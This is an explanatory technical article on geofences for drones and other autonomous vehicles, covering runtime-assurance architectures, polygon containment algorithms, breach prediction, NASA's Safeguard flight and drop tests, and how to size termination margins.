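# Geofencing for autonomous vehicles, and how to detect when the fence fails

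## What is a geofence, and why put one around a machine that cannot be fully verified?

A geofence is a computed boundary on a map, together with the system that detects when a vehicle is about to cross it and prevents the crossing. Most published work on geofences concerns unmanned aircraft, but the idea also applies to cars, boats and underwater vehicles.

Suppose a small drone is photographing the crop in an empty field with a road along its eastern edge. It flies up and down in parallel strips under the control of an autopilot, which reads the sensors, follows the planned route and sets the speed of each propeller. A crash into the wheat would cost the owner a drone, but a crash onto the road in front of a car could kill someone. The geofence, or fence for short, is the whole system meant to keep the drone off the road even when the autopilot goes wrong. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation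 through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, a NASA paper by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes studies of almost this mission, farm flights over uninhabited fields. The studies classed a failure of the fence as catastrophic, because an escaped drone can endanger other aircraft or people on the ground.

### The parts of a fence

The field is a stay-in region, which the vehicle must not leave. If a farmhouse stands in the middle of it, the operator can draw a stay-out region around the house, which the vehicle must not enter. Terms for these regions vary. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) calls them "keep-in" and "keep-out" fences, and *DesCert* (2022) calls them "inclusion" and "exclusion" fences. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, calls the stay-in function "geo-caging" and covers it in *ED-270*, separately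 from *ED-269* (2020) on "geo-fencing". The computer represents each region as a polygon, a closed chain of straight edges, with a floor and a ceiling altitude.

The main controller is the autopilot or other autonomy software that flies or drives the vehicle. It is large, it changes often, and nobody has fully verified it. A monitor runs alongside it. This much smaller, separately checked component tracks the vehicle's position and triggers a response when the vehicle gets too close to the boundary.

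*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, defines "too close" with three nested boundaries. The hard boundary is the limit that the vehicle must never cross, here the edge of the field along the road. A moving drone cannot stop on the spot, so a monitor that waited for the hard boundary would always act too late. The terminate boundary is therefore further in, at a distance ε from the hard boundary, where ε is the greatest distance that the vehicle could still travel after termination begins. Termination means forcibly ending the mission, for example by cutting motor power or releasing a parachute (a ground vehicle would brake to a stop). The warning boundary is further in still, at a distance that depends on ε times an adjustable factor greater than one. When the drone crosses it, the monitor alerts the pilot or the autopilot while there is still some time to turn the drone round. The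 two inner boundaries shift during the flight because a faster drone travels further after termination begins.

### Where the position comes from

Most geofences get the vehicle's position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts a radio signal containing the time it was sent and the data needed to calculate the satellite's position at that time. The receiver subtracts the sending time from the arrival time and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. This distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three spheres meet at two points, one of which is normally far out in space, so three satellites would be enough to locate the receiver if it had a perfect clock.

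A GNSS receiver has a cheap clock, and a clock error of one microsecond shifts every measured distance by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, which requires a fourth satellite. If satellite $i$ is at the known position $s_i$, the receiver is at $x$ and its clock is off by $b$, then the measured distance is $r_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Four such equations determine the three coordinates of $x$ and the value of $b$. With more than four satellites, the receiver computes a best fit. Because the receiver calculates distance from arrival time, a signal that bounces off a building and arrives late adds about 30 centimetres to the measured distance for every nanosecond of delay. The receiver reports the resulting position in the same format as a correct one. Young and colleagues list reflections, weakened signals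 and jamming among the reasons why GNSS alone cannot guarantee that a vehicle stays inside its limits.

### Three jobs under one name

People say "geofence" for systems with quite different purposes, and success at one of them is poor evidence of success at another.

Some geofences only alert the pilot. The European standard EN 4709-003 (*Aerospace series*, 2026) calls this "geo-awareness": the function detects a possible breach of an airspace limit and alerts the remote pilot. The pilot then has to act, and the aircraft can still cross the limit if the pilot ignores the alert. *Study and Recommendations regarding Unmanned Aircraft System Geo-Limitations*, an earlier report from the European aviation regulator EASA, also treats warnings to the pilot and geo-fencing as separate features.

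Other fences restrain a careless or ill-informed operator. EN 4709-003 uses "geofencing" only for an optional function that changes the drone's path without any action by the pilot. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing* reports that, as of 2021, the drone maker DJI's products had keep-out fences around restricted areas. There is clear demand for such fences, as Young and colleagues cite more than 100 reports a month to the US Federal Aviation Administration of drones flown where or how they should not be. The designers of these fences trust the autopilot but not the human, so it makes sense to build the fence into the autopilot.

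The survey drone needs a fence for a third purpose, to contain the machine's own errors. No one is flying it by hand, and the autopilot could freeze, lose track of its position or simply fly off. Dill and colleagues recall a much larger aircraft, an unmanned military helicopter called the MQ-8 Fire Scout, that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered the protected airspace around Washington. A fence inside the autopilot is a bad idea for this purpose because the two can fail together. Dill and colleagues found that commercial drones of the time typically ran the fence on the autopilot's own processor and operating system, using the autopilot's own sensors. Such a fence may stop a hobbyist from straying towards an airport but do nothing when the autopilot crashes. From here on, "fence" means one that has to contain the machine.

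### Why not verify the autopilot instead?

Engineers can come close to ruling out errors in a small program by testing it thoroughly or proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Both methods are hard to apply to a whole autopilot. If an autopilot reads ten sensors and each reading takes one of a hundred values, there are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible inputs at a single instant, and testing a million of them every second would take about three million years. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* that nobody can test a drone against every input signal and every fault, and that the finished software may also behave a little differently from the design because of computational errors. They expect proofs to be hardest for algorithms that adapt or reconfigure themselves.

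Learned controllers are even harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights, over thousands to millions of rounds. The result is a large collection of numbers, with no line for "turn back before the road" that an inspector could check.

The remaining option is to fly the controller and count failures. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) repeats an earlier estimate that traditional verification of autonomous control may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Such totals depend heavily on how rare failures must be, so the figure deserves little weight by itself, but a short calculation shows where such numbers come from. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours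 is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, testers need $e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05$, or about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure in a million hours, a thousand drones flying day and night would need four months. For one in a billion hours, roughly the design target for catastrophic faults in airliners, the same fleet would need more than 340 years. On a strict reading, a software update resets the count to zero.

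So testing can be feasible for modest targets and large fleets, but it is hopeless for a new controller with a demanding target, which is when people use a geofence.

### A small controller over a large one

The alternative is to leave the large controller unverified and verify a small monitor that can take over from it, or stop the vehicle, during operation. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Afman and colleagues compare a fence to the safety guards on a motorway, which keep a car out of oncoming traffic whatever the driver does.

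Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described an early version in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). They designed it for factories and defence systems, where managers kept outdated software because one bad update could halt everything. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority result, which helps when a computer breaks but not when the program itself is wrong, since every copy makes the same mistake. In their Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller does the work, while a simpler trusted unit stands between it and the rest of the system and can lock it into a safe state. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright, and invited audiences to insert any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran. They report that the changes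 could improve the balancing but never degrade it. They don't give the number of attempts, so the demonstration is a proof of concept and provides little evidence about failure rates.

Sha and colleagues also sort a physical system's conditions into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap, like the distance between a walker and a cliff edge. For the survey drone, the interior of the field is operational, being over the road is the mishap, and the strip between the terminate boundary and the hard boundary is the margin.

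A simple component can check the output of a complicated one that nobody can verify. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter any item. One quick pass checks that its output is in order, and a timer limits how long it can take. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program runs instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and usually quick.

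Checking whether a list is sorted takes only a short program, but no short program can check whether "bank left ten degrees" is the right command for a survey. Sha therefore has the monitor reject any command that might take the vehicle out of the region from which the simple controller could still recover it, and allow all others. He points to the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. He thinks the elaborate controller should stay within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

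A fence is a simple instance of the same design. Its monitor needs no model of surveying or photography, because it only compares a position with a polygon, and its trusted controller can be as simple as a relay that cuts the motors. Young and colleagues describe NASA's prototype fence, Safeguard, as a Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a disagreement about how good the backup has to be. One school of thought requires heavy verification of the backup and the monitor, while another assumes nothing about the backup's safety. The disagreement matters less when the backup is a motor cut-off, because a drone without power comes down whatever its software does, but somebody still has to show that the relay opens.

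The idea has since spread to machine learning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems with deep-learning components and cites earlier work on reinforcement learning. Hobbs and colleagues analysed the safety of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a crewed aircraft while a separate system kept it inside a geofence and prevented collisions. Their plan also includes a human safety pilot on board as the last line of defence.

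### What containment rests on

With Simplex, the fence has to be proven safe instead of the autopilot. Dill and colleagues hope that if a drone reliably stays where it can do little harm, regulators might relax some requirements on the rest of it. Official containment rules set what is required in return. Young and colleagues list nine design criteria for a fence, from data integrity to interference. These can be reduced to five conditions for judging whether a fence will hold.

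1. The position is true. If the computed position is 50 metres too far west, the drone can be over the road while the monitor places it safely above the wheat.
2. The boundary data are right. An error of 0.001 degrees in the latitude of one corner moves that corner by about 111 metres, and a monitor with perfect software will then guard the wrong line.
3. The monitor predicts the breach in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at a legal distance from another but closing too fast to avoid it. A drone heading for the road at full speed can likewise be inside the field and already past saving.
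4. The response works. The motors stop, or the parachute opens, and the vehicle comes to rest within the distance that the designers assumed. Young and colleagues connect the terminate signal to a separate, high-integrity mechanism for this reason, because off-the-shelf parts may fail.
5. The monitor is running, and it is independent of what it monitors. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) identifies the gap in the original Simplex design, which protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the safety controller, the protection is gone.

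The fence works only when all five hold. If each held on 99% of flights, independently of the others, all five would hold on about 95%. On most of the remaining flights nobody would notice the failure, because the drone would fly its strips and land without approaching the road, so a failed monitor or a wrong polygon would not change the flight.

Even a fence that meets every condition limits only where the vehicle goes. It does not protect a farm worker who has walked into the field, and cutting the power can increase the danger to that person because it makes the drone fall. Dill and colleagues accept a plain power cut where a crash is acceptable, such as over an uninhabited field, and suggest something more elaborate, such as a parachute, near people. Afman and colleagues would likewise use a kill switch above empty fields, to stop a drone from drifting into a nearby schoolyard, but above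 a crowd they would use wings that let it glide to a safe area. Bringing the drone down in the field protects people on the road, but the safety of anyone in the field depends on the operator having checked that it was empty and on its staying empty until the drone lands.

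## How does a fence work out that the vehicle is about to cross the boundary?

Several times a second, the monitor receives a new position and checks whether the vehicle is inside the polygon and whether it will still be inside a few seconds later. A person could see the first answer at a glance on a map, but a computer has to calculate it from a list of corner coordinates.

### Inside or outside

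Suppose the survey field has six corners, measured in metres east and north of its south-western corner: A (0, 0), B (200, 0), C (200, 60), D (200, 120), E (100, 60) and F (0, 120). The road runs along the straight eastern edge from B to D, and C is an extra surveyed point on that edge. A wood fills a V-shaped notch in the northern side, with the tip of the notch at E.

Ray casting draws a line from the vehicle to infinity in any direction and counts how often the line crosses the boundary. The far end of the line is outside, and each crossing switches between inside and outside, so an odd count means the vehicle is inside. For a drone at (40, 80), in the western part of the field, a line due east leaves the field at about x = 67, where the wood begins, re-enters it at about x = 133 and leaves again at x = 200. The line crosses the boundary three times, so the drone is inside. A line due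 east from (100, 80), above the trees, crosses it only twice, so a drone there is outside.

The winding number is another way to get the same answer. It is the number of full turns an observer at the drone's position makes while facing a walker who goes once round the boundary. An observer inside the field makes one full turn, while one outside turns back and forth for a total of zero. A computer can find this number without measuring angles by adding 1 each time the walker crosses the eastward line heading north and subtracting 1 for each crossing heading south. For a walk round from A to F, the total is +1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for the drone at (40, 80) and −1 + 1 = 0 for the one above the trees.

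Both methods need care when the line passes exactly through a corner. From (40, 60), a line due east goes through E and then C. Counting each corner once gives two crossings, and counting every edge the line touches gives four. Both counts put the drone outside, although it is well inside the field. The usual fix is to count an edge only if one end is strictly north of the line and the other is on the line or south of it. Both edges at E then count, but only one of the two at C does, which gives the correct total of three.

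When a drone is exactly on an edge, the result of the boundary check depends on whether the programmer wrote "less than" or "less than or equal to", and on how the computer rounds. A fence can avoid this ambiguity by treating every point within a few centimetres of an edge as a breach. This has almost no downside, because the fence should already have ended the mission further inside the boundary.

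Self-crossing polygons are more dangerous. Suppose the operator enters a rectangular stay-out region around the farmhouse but swaps the last two corners. The outline becomes a bow tie, and half of the protected area counts as open airspace. Ray casting and winding numbers both give this wrong answer. Their results differ for other shapes, such as an outline that loops twice round the same point, where ray casting counts an even number of crossings (outside) and the winding number is two (inside). For NASA's Safeguard fence, Young and colleagues allow a polygon of any shape or size, provided that it closes and none of its edges cross.

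NASA researchers have proved several properties of ray-casting algorithms, as well as testing them. *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, by Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, describes earlier work that modelled the algorithms in PVS, a theorem prover in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The PolyCARP software library provides the algorithms in several programming languages, and Safeguard uses its own implementation of them. Young and colleagues report that working in PVS helped them find corner cases, including problematic geometries.

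A proof covers every point and polygon that meets its assumptions, whereas a test covers only those that somebody thought to try. But the proof assumes that the coordinates are correct, so it cannot show that the drone is where the receiver reports it to be, or that the operator entered the right field. Proofs in PVS also use exact real numbers, whereas a flight computer rounds them, so the running program has to be checked separately against the proved algorithm.

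Some fences are circles rather than polygons, so the only check needed is to compare the vehicle's distance from the centre with the radius. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* points out that circles take less computation but fit complicated sites badly.

### From position to prediction

A vehicle inside the fence may already be moving too fast to stop before the boundary. For each edge of the fence, the monitor must therefore calculate the distance $d$ to the nearest point on the edge and the closure rate $c$, which is the part of the vehicle's velocity that points towards that point. If the velocity stays the same, the time to breach is roughly $d/c$.

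Suppose the drone is at (150, 30) and flying at 10 m/s, made up of 6 m/s eastwards and 8 m/s northwards.

| Edge | Distance | Closure rate | Time to breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern edge (A to B) | 30 m | −8 m/s | none, moving away |
| Road (B to D) | 50 m | 6 m/s | 8.3 s |
| Eastern side of the notch (D to E) | 51 m | 3.8 m/s | 13.6 s |

The drone is also moving away from the two remaining edges. The nearest edge is not a danger on this course, and the drone would cross the road's edge long before it reached the wood. The monitor has to repeat the calculation at every update because the estimate holds only while the drone keeps its course. If the drone turned due east at the same speed, the time to the road would drop from 8.3 to 5 seconds.

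Balachandran and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to warn. The vehicle needs room to brake, and it also moves between position updates, and the position itself is uncertain. They add the three distances:

$$d^* = c\,\Delta p + 2\sigma + \frac{c^2}{2a}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the time between updates, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position error, and $a$ is the deceleration the vehicle can achieve. With five updates a second, $\sigma$ = 1.5 m and $a$ = 3 m/s², the warning comes when the drone in the example is 1.2 + 3 + 6 = 10.2 m from the road. If the drone flew straight at the road at 10 m/s, it would need 21.7 m, because the braking term grows with the square of the closure rate. The formula covers a controlled stop by a multicopter, and a fence that cuts the motors needs a different margin.

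The computer's processing time also matters, because the vehicle keeps moving during the check. In *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing*, checking for a violation took about 0.27 seconds on a small drone with a Raspberry Pi computer. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels 2.7 m in that time.

If a field has no notches, the monitor can treat each edge as an infinitely long line, because the whole field lies on one side of it. This field has a notch, and the line through D and E, extended south-west, runs across the field to corner A. A fence that used the whole line would warn of a breach in the middle of the wheat. Balachandran and colleagues therefore use only the edge itself for fields with notches and for stay-out regions. They proved in PVS that keeping the closure rate below the limit is enough to keep the vehicle from crossing an edge, at least when the update interval and the position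 error are negligible. The proof leaves out two of the three terms in their formula, and a real fence has to cover those two with measured values.

A three-year project of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the aircraft maker Volocopter and the research centre CISPA produced a monitor with the same ingredients. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the monitor, which is written in RTLola. Engineers use this language to state formulas over streams of sensor readings, and a tool turns the formulas into a monitor. An earlier version tested whether the line of the vehicle's movement intersects the polygon. The 2024 version also computes the smallest distance to each edge and estimates the time until a breach.

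The team integrated this monitor into the ground station, where it informs the remote pilot. The pilot still has to respond to a breach, and the paper mentions automatic responses only as a possible next step. The team tested its monitors on recorded flights, in simulation, on the aircraft's actual hardware and in flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone with a payload of up to 200 kg, though not all of the monitors reached flight tests. The paper is good evidence that engineers can use one specification unchanged throughout development, but it gives no rate of missed or false breach predictions.

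A monitor built from streams can also crash because a value is missing. This can happen when one formula runs whenever a new position arrives but reads a value that exists only once a second. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn (2026), in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, developed a check that finds such mismatches before flight. They prove that no program can correctly identify them in every specification, so their check rejects some specifications that are safe. For example, it cannot infer that a number above 7 is also above 5. Checking an 86-line geofence specification took about 0.6 seconds on a laptop. A specification that passes will not crash from missing values, but its formulas can still be wrong.

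### Safeguard: a separate box with two wires

Safeguard, a device designed by Young and colleagues, makes the prediction using its own processor, power supply and navigation unit, which combines a GPS receiver, inertial sensors and an altimeter. The team aimed for a box of about 2.5 by 5 by 7.5 cm, weighing about 230 grams. Before the flight, the operator loads the corners of one stay-in region and any number of stay-out regions, and a few parameters describing how the aircraft moves. During the flight, the box needs no input from any other system on board. Its outputs pass through optical isolators, which transmit them as light and block electrical signals from the drone. The box also accepts position data from a second source that does not depend on GPS. For the tests, the team used Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground.

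At each update, the software checks for an impending breach using both ray casting and winding numbers. It then sets each of two output lines to "compliant" or "violation". The warning line usually goes to the autopilot, and the terminate line goes to the separate termination mechanism. Both lines start in the "violation" state, which keeps the drone on the ground until the box has confirmed that its position is acceptable. A third output carries diagnostic messages and plays no part in containment.

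Using two detection methods protects against a programming error in one of them, but not against a false position or a misplaced corner, because both use the same coordinates. To guard against software errors more generally, the team followed NASA's standard for mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft. They also tested each formally verified function in large numbers of randomly varied simulated flights, because crashing that many real drones would be impractical.

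Young and colleagues reported flight tests in 2017 with an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. For one series, they drew a rectangular stay-in region over part of the site and left Safeguard disconnected so that it could not stop the drone from crossing the boundary. The drone crossed many times while Safeguard recorded its state as safe, warning, terminate or violation. The team found no false alarms and no missed detections. Warnings also came further from the boundary when the drone approached faster, as the design intended.

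This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how rarely Safeguard fails. The paper does not give the number of crossings, and even 30 crossings without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. It also does not describe any independent tracking of the drone, so the series mainly tested whether the outputs matched the computed position and is weaker evidence that the position was right.

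For a second series, the team set up a stay-in region along a street, with stay-out regions over the buildings and road junctions. They programmed the drone to fly about 200 metres at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres, on a route that deliberately entered the stay-out region over a junction. This time the warning line triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away from the boundary. The autopilot then resumed the route, and the drone bounced twice more. It was flying more slowly on these attempts, so it got closer to the junction before each warning. This division of labour kept the drone out of the stay-out region, but Safeguard had no way to signal to the autopilot that the route was impossible.

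The team then simulated an autopilot failure. The drone stopped responding to commands, including the warning, and carried on towards the junction. When it reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered the termination and the drone stayed out of the forbidden region. The team used a forced landing as the termination to avoid destroying a drone on every flight. A landing needs working motors and some flight control, which a real failure might have disabled. The test therefore shows that the terminate signal comes in time for a landing, but not how far the drone would have travelled with its motors off.

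### Correcting the course continuously

Safeguard leaves the autopilot in full control until one of the two lines changes state. The alternative is to adjust each command slightly as the vehicle approaches the boundary, so that the vehicle slows down or turns without a sudden takeover.

Balachandran and colleagues did this with their limit on the closure rate. Their filter multiplies the pilot's velocity command by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted motion within the limit. In simulation, a pilot with unsteady hands flew a drone around a building inside a stay-out region. The drone entered the region at several points without the filter, but never entered it with the filter on, for either of the two outlines they tried. The simulation assumed that the filter had the drone's exact position and an exact model of the drone.

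A control barrier function expresses the same idea more generally. It is a quantity $h$ that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. For a geofence, $h$ can simply be the distance to the boundary, counted as negative outside. The controller must then keep

$$\dot h + \kappa h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. In plain terms, the vehicle may approach the boundary no faster than $\kappa$ times the distance that is left. With $\kappa$ = 0.5 per second, it may approach at 10 m/s from 20 metres away but only at 1 m/s from 2 metres away. Even at the fastest permitted approach, the distance shrinks as $e^{-\kappa t}$ and never reaches zero.

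A vehicle may be unable to stay inside the fence even when commanded to, because braking and steering change its speed and direction first and its position only later. The controller in Yu and Scheidegger's *PCARNN–DCBF* (2025) therefore predicts where the car will be in 0.3 seconds if it carries out the driver's or autopilot's current command. If the distance to the boundary would shrink by more than a set fraction in that time, typically 40 to 45%, the controller searches for the smallest change to the steering and the driving or braking force that would prevent this. If it finds none, the car brakes as hard as it can.

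Predicting a crossing requires a model of the car. Yu and Scheidegger start from a standard physical model that merges the two wheels of each axle into one, and use neural networks to learn corrections to it. The corrections have two parts, one for how the car moves without commands and one for how it responds to them. Because of this split, the predicted acceleration changes in proportion to the command, which keeps the search small enough to run in real time.

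They tested the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an electric Audi e-tron (397 scenarios, 145 of them unsafe) and a petrol Lincoln MKZ (258 scenarios, 98 unsafe). The scenarios mixed speeds below and above 8 m/s with gentle and sharp steering. The main score combines three kinds of error: breaches the controller did not predict, unnecessary interventions, and interventions that did not keep the car inside the boundary. A perfect controller scores 1. The table shows the best-scoring version of each model and the share of safe cases in which it intervened unnecessarily.

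| Model of the car | Audi: score | Audi: needless | Lincoln: score | Lincoln: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with two-part learned corrections | 0.935 | 6.6% | 0.922 | 5.0% |
| Physics with a single learned correction | 0.913 | 6.0% | 0.748 | 6.2% |
| Neural network only | 0.910 | 7.7% | 0.771 | 5.6% |
| Physics only | 0.850 | 7.7% | 0.832 | 4.4% |
| Physics with more exact steering geometry | 0.896 | 12.0% | 0.905 | 8.8% |

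The two-part model scores highest on both cars, but on the Lincoln, the physical model with better steering geometry comes within 0.02 of it without any learning, though it makes unnecessary interventions more often. The two-part model's lead also depends on precise tuning. When Yu and Scheidegger changed the permitted shrinkage for the Audi from 45% to 46%, the two-part model's score fell from 0.935 to 0.901, below that of the neural network alone.

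Steering matters a great deal to the two-part models, which scored about 0.6 on both cars when the controller could only brake. A cruder method, which simulates full braking for up to five seconds and steps in if the car would end up outside, reached about 0.8 with the best models. Braking distance may be part of the reason. A car heading straight for the boundary at 20 m/s covers 6 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it first breaks the 45% rule in its basic form when the boundary is about 13 metres away, but braking from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres. The inequality keeps the car inside only if the car can physically satisfy it from then on, and Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that they have not proved this for their settings. Their controller can also exceed the permitted shrinkage, at a heavy penalty, when the search would otherwise fail.

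All of these results come from simulations with a fixed boundary, no moving obstacles and no error in the car's position. A score of 0.935 is a reasonable start for keeping a test car on its track, but it is far from what a fence needs if a single escape can kill someone.

The two designs also differ in what engineers have to verify. For a cut-off like Safeguard's, they must show that the monitor detects the approach and that the vehicle stops within a known distance. A barrier-function controller intervenes more gently and lets the mission continue, but its safety depends on how well it predicts the vehicle's response to each command. Here the predictions come from networks with 50,000 to 150,000 learned parameters, so verifying the fence now involves part of the problem it was meant to avoid. An operator can use both designs, with continuous correction to keep the vehicle away from the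 boundary and a separate cut-off in case the correction fails. The cut-off should then act less often, but it needs just as large a margin, because it still has to stop a vehicle that the correction has failed to slow down.

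## How far inside the boundary must the fence act, and what should it do?

The terminate boundary lies a distance ε inside the hard boundary, to leave room for the distance the drone travels after termination begins. If ε is too small, the drone can escape even when the fence works as designed. If ε is too large, the fence ends flights that were in no danger of crossing the hard boundary, and the margin takes up much of the field.

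### Adding up the distance

For a multicopter whose fence cuts the motors, ε has five parts:

$$\varepsilon = v\,t_d + v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} + w + e + r$$

The first part is the distance the drone flies towards the boundary at speed $v$ during the delay $t_d$, while the monitor finishes its check and the cut-off acts. The second is the horizontal distance it covers while falling from height $h$. Without air, the fall takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and the drone keeps its horizontal speed throughout. The term $w$ corrects this second distance for wind and air resistance, $e$ allows for position error, and $r$ is a reserve for effects the designers have not measured.

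Speed, height and delay are easy to obtain. The position error depends on the installation as well as the receiver. When a NASA team moved Safeguard's GPS antennas from a lower tray to the drone's upper deck, the error shrank several-fold. Putting a trustworthy bound on the error during a flight is harder. The remaining quantity, $w$, is difficult to calculate because the propellers still produce some lift as they slow down, so the NASA team measured it by dropping two drones.

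### Two falls at NASA

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes the preparations for a competition in which companies' drones would search a simulated disaster area of 50 by 50 metres. Safeguard was to keep the drones inside a larger boundary. They would fly at speeds of up to 5 m/s and heights of up to 30 metres, in winds of up to 15 knots (7.7 m/s).

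The team used a small explosive cutter to stop a drone by severing the cable to its motors. Relays that could interrupt the large current in that cable would have been big and heavy and might have overheated. The autopilot kept its own power to record the fall. In six earlier flights, Safeguard's signal only lit a lamp, and in two more the cutter severed a wire that was not connected to the drone's power.

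The first drone to carry a live cutter was a six-rotor Tarot X6. It was supposed to fly a search pattern and then head for the south-western boundary. When the operator raised it to 30 metres by hand and switched to automatic flight, it unexpectedly shot upwards. Its autopilot then began an emergency landing without holding its position, so an 8-knot wind carried it west towards the boundary as it descended. The safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard calculated that the drone was too close to the boundary for its speed and cut the motors, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

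The drone was malfunctioning and had not begun its planned run, although the report's abstract calls this an intentional termination. The event is more valuable as evidence because it was a real demand, meaning that the vehicle would have left its area unless the fence acted. At its recorded speeds of about 4.5 m/s sideways and 2.5 m/s downwards, the drone would have drifted about 70 metres further before landing, much more than the distance remaining to the boundary.

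The second drone, an eight-rotor DJI S1000, did follow its plan. It completed the search pattern and flew towards the boundary, and Safeguard's signal cut its power. The team had used the first drone's fall to estimate where the second would land, and the net they had put there caught it.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height when the motors stopped | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
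| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Drag-free fall | 11 m | 11.8 m |
| Fall with Safeguard's acceleration setting | 14.5 m | 18 m |
| Actual distance | about 17 m | about 15 m |

The fifth row reflects how Safeguard calculates its margin. It assumes that the drone might accelerate towards the boundary during one computing step of 0.55 seconds, and calculates the fall from the resulting higher speed. For these flights, the team also relied on the assumed acceleration to cover the wind, and set the "landing buffer" to zero. On the Tarot they chose 2 m/s², which made the calculated fall almost 3 metres too short. Matching the real fall would have taken 4 m/s². The drone still landed inside, presumably because Safeguard also adds allowances for position error and for the polygon's edges. On the S1000 they chose 4 m/s², and the calculated fall was about 3 metres too long. The Tarot's real distance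 is an estimate because both recorders lost the end of the fall. The team extended the curves to the ground and compared the result with the landing spot in photographs.

The S1000 fell for about 3 seconds, rather than the 2.4 seconds it would have taken without drag, because air resistance and the propellers, which were still spinning down, slowed its descent. At 4.9 m/s, the longer fall accounts for nearly all of the extra 3 metres. Air resistance also slowed the drone's forward motion, but less than it would have in still air, because the wind was behind it.

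Geuther and colleagues instead expressed the whole excess as a distance per knot of wind. Scaled to a fall from 30 metres, it was 0.59 metres per knot for the Tarot and 0.54 for the S1000. At the average of 0.57, a 15-knot wind adds 8.6 metres, so an aircraft that falls from 30 metres while flying at 5 m/s would travel 21 metres horizontally. A second model, which an earlier NASA project had used to predict where a disabled aircraft would land, gave 18 to 20 metres. When the team varied the drag by 20% and the wind by 2 knots in that model, the longest distance was 22.5 metres. They therefore recommended a landing buffer of 10 metres and an acceleration setting of 2 m/s² for its original purpose.

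This is a sensible figure for that competition. Even a drone moving as fast as a 15-knot wind for 3 seconds would travel only 23 metres. But the agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks, because the team fitted both to the same two falls, in winds of 6 and 8 knots. The recommendation also assumes a fall from 30 metres, whereas the malfunctioning Tarot was at 39 metres when Safeguard stopped it. By the team's scaling, a 15-knot wind would carry a drone falling from that height 11 metres further, which is more than the landing buffer, although the acceleration setting would cover the difference. A malfunctioning drone can exceed the limits in the flight plan, so the margin has to cover the speeds and heights it can actually reach.

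The next table combines all the terms for a fall from 30 metres in a 15-knot wind. It uses Safeguard's computing step as the delay and the earlier example's standard deviation of 1.5 metres for the position error. The second column of figures is for a survey drone flying twice as fast as the competitors.

| Term | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 0.55 s | 2.8 m | 5.5 m |
| Drag-free fall | 12.4 m | 24.7 m |
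| Wind and air resistance | 8.6 m | 8.6 m |
| Position error (two standard deviations) | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Reserve | 1.4 m | 1.4 m |
| Total | 28 m | 43 m |

NASA first chose a stadium for the competition with only 27 metres between the search area and the nearest boundary. The organisers later picked a motor-racing track with about 40 metres. The competition was then postponed, and the team had not yet flown tests with the larger boundary.

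### A buffer as wide as the flight height

Most operators cannot measure a buffer by dropping two drones, but regulators offer a simpler rule. European and UK authorities assess medium-risk drone flights using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) explains that the operator first defines a volume for normal flight. This is surrounded by a contingency volume, where the crew or the drone tries to return to normal flight. Beyond that is the ground risk buffer, a strip of ground where an out-of-control drone should come down. In the terms used here, the terminate boundary is at or just inside the outer edge of the contingency volume, and the hard boundary is the outer edge of the ground risk buffer.

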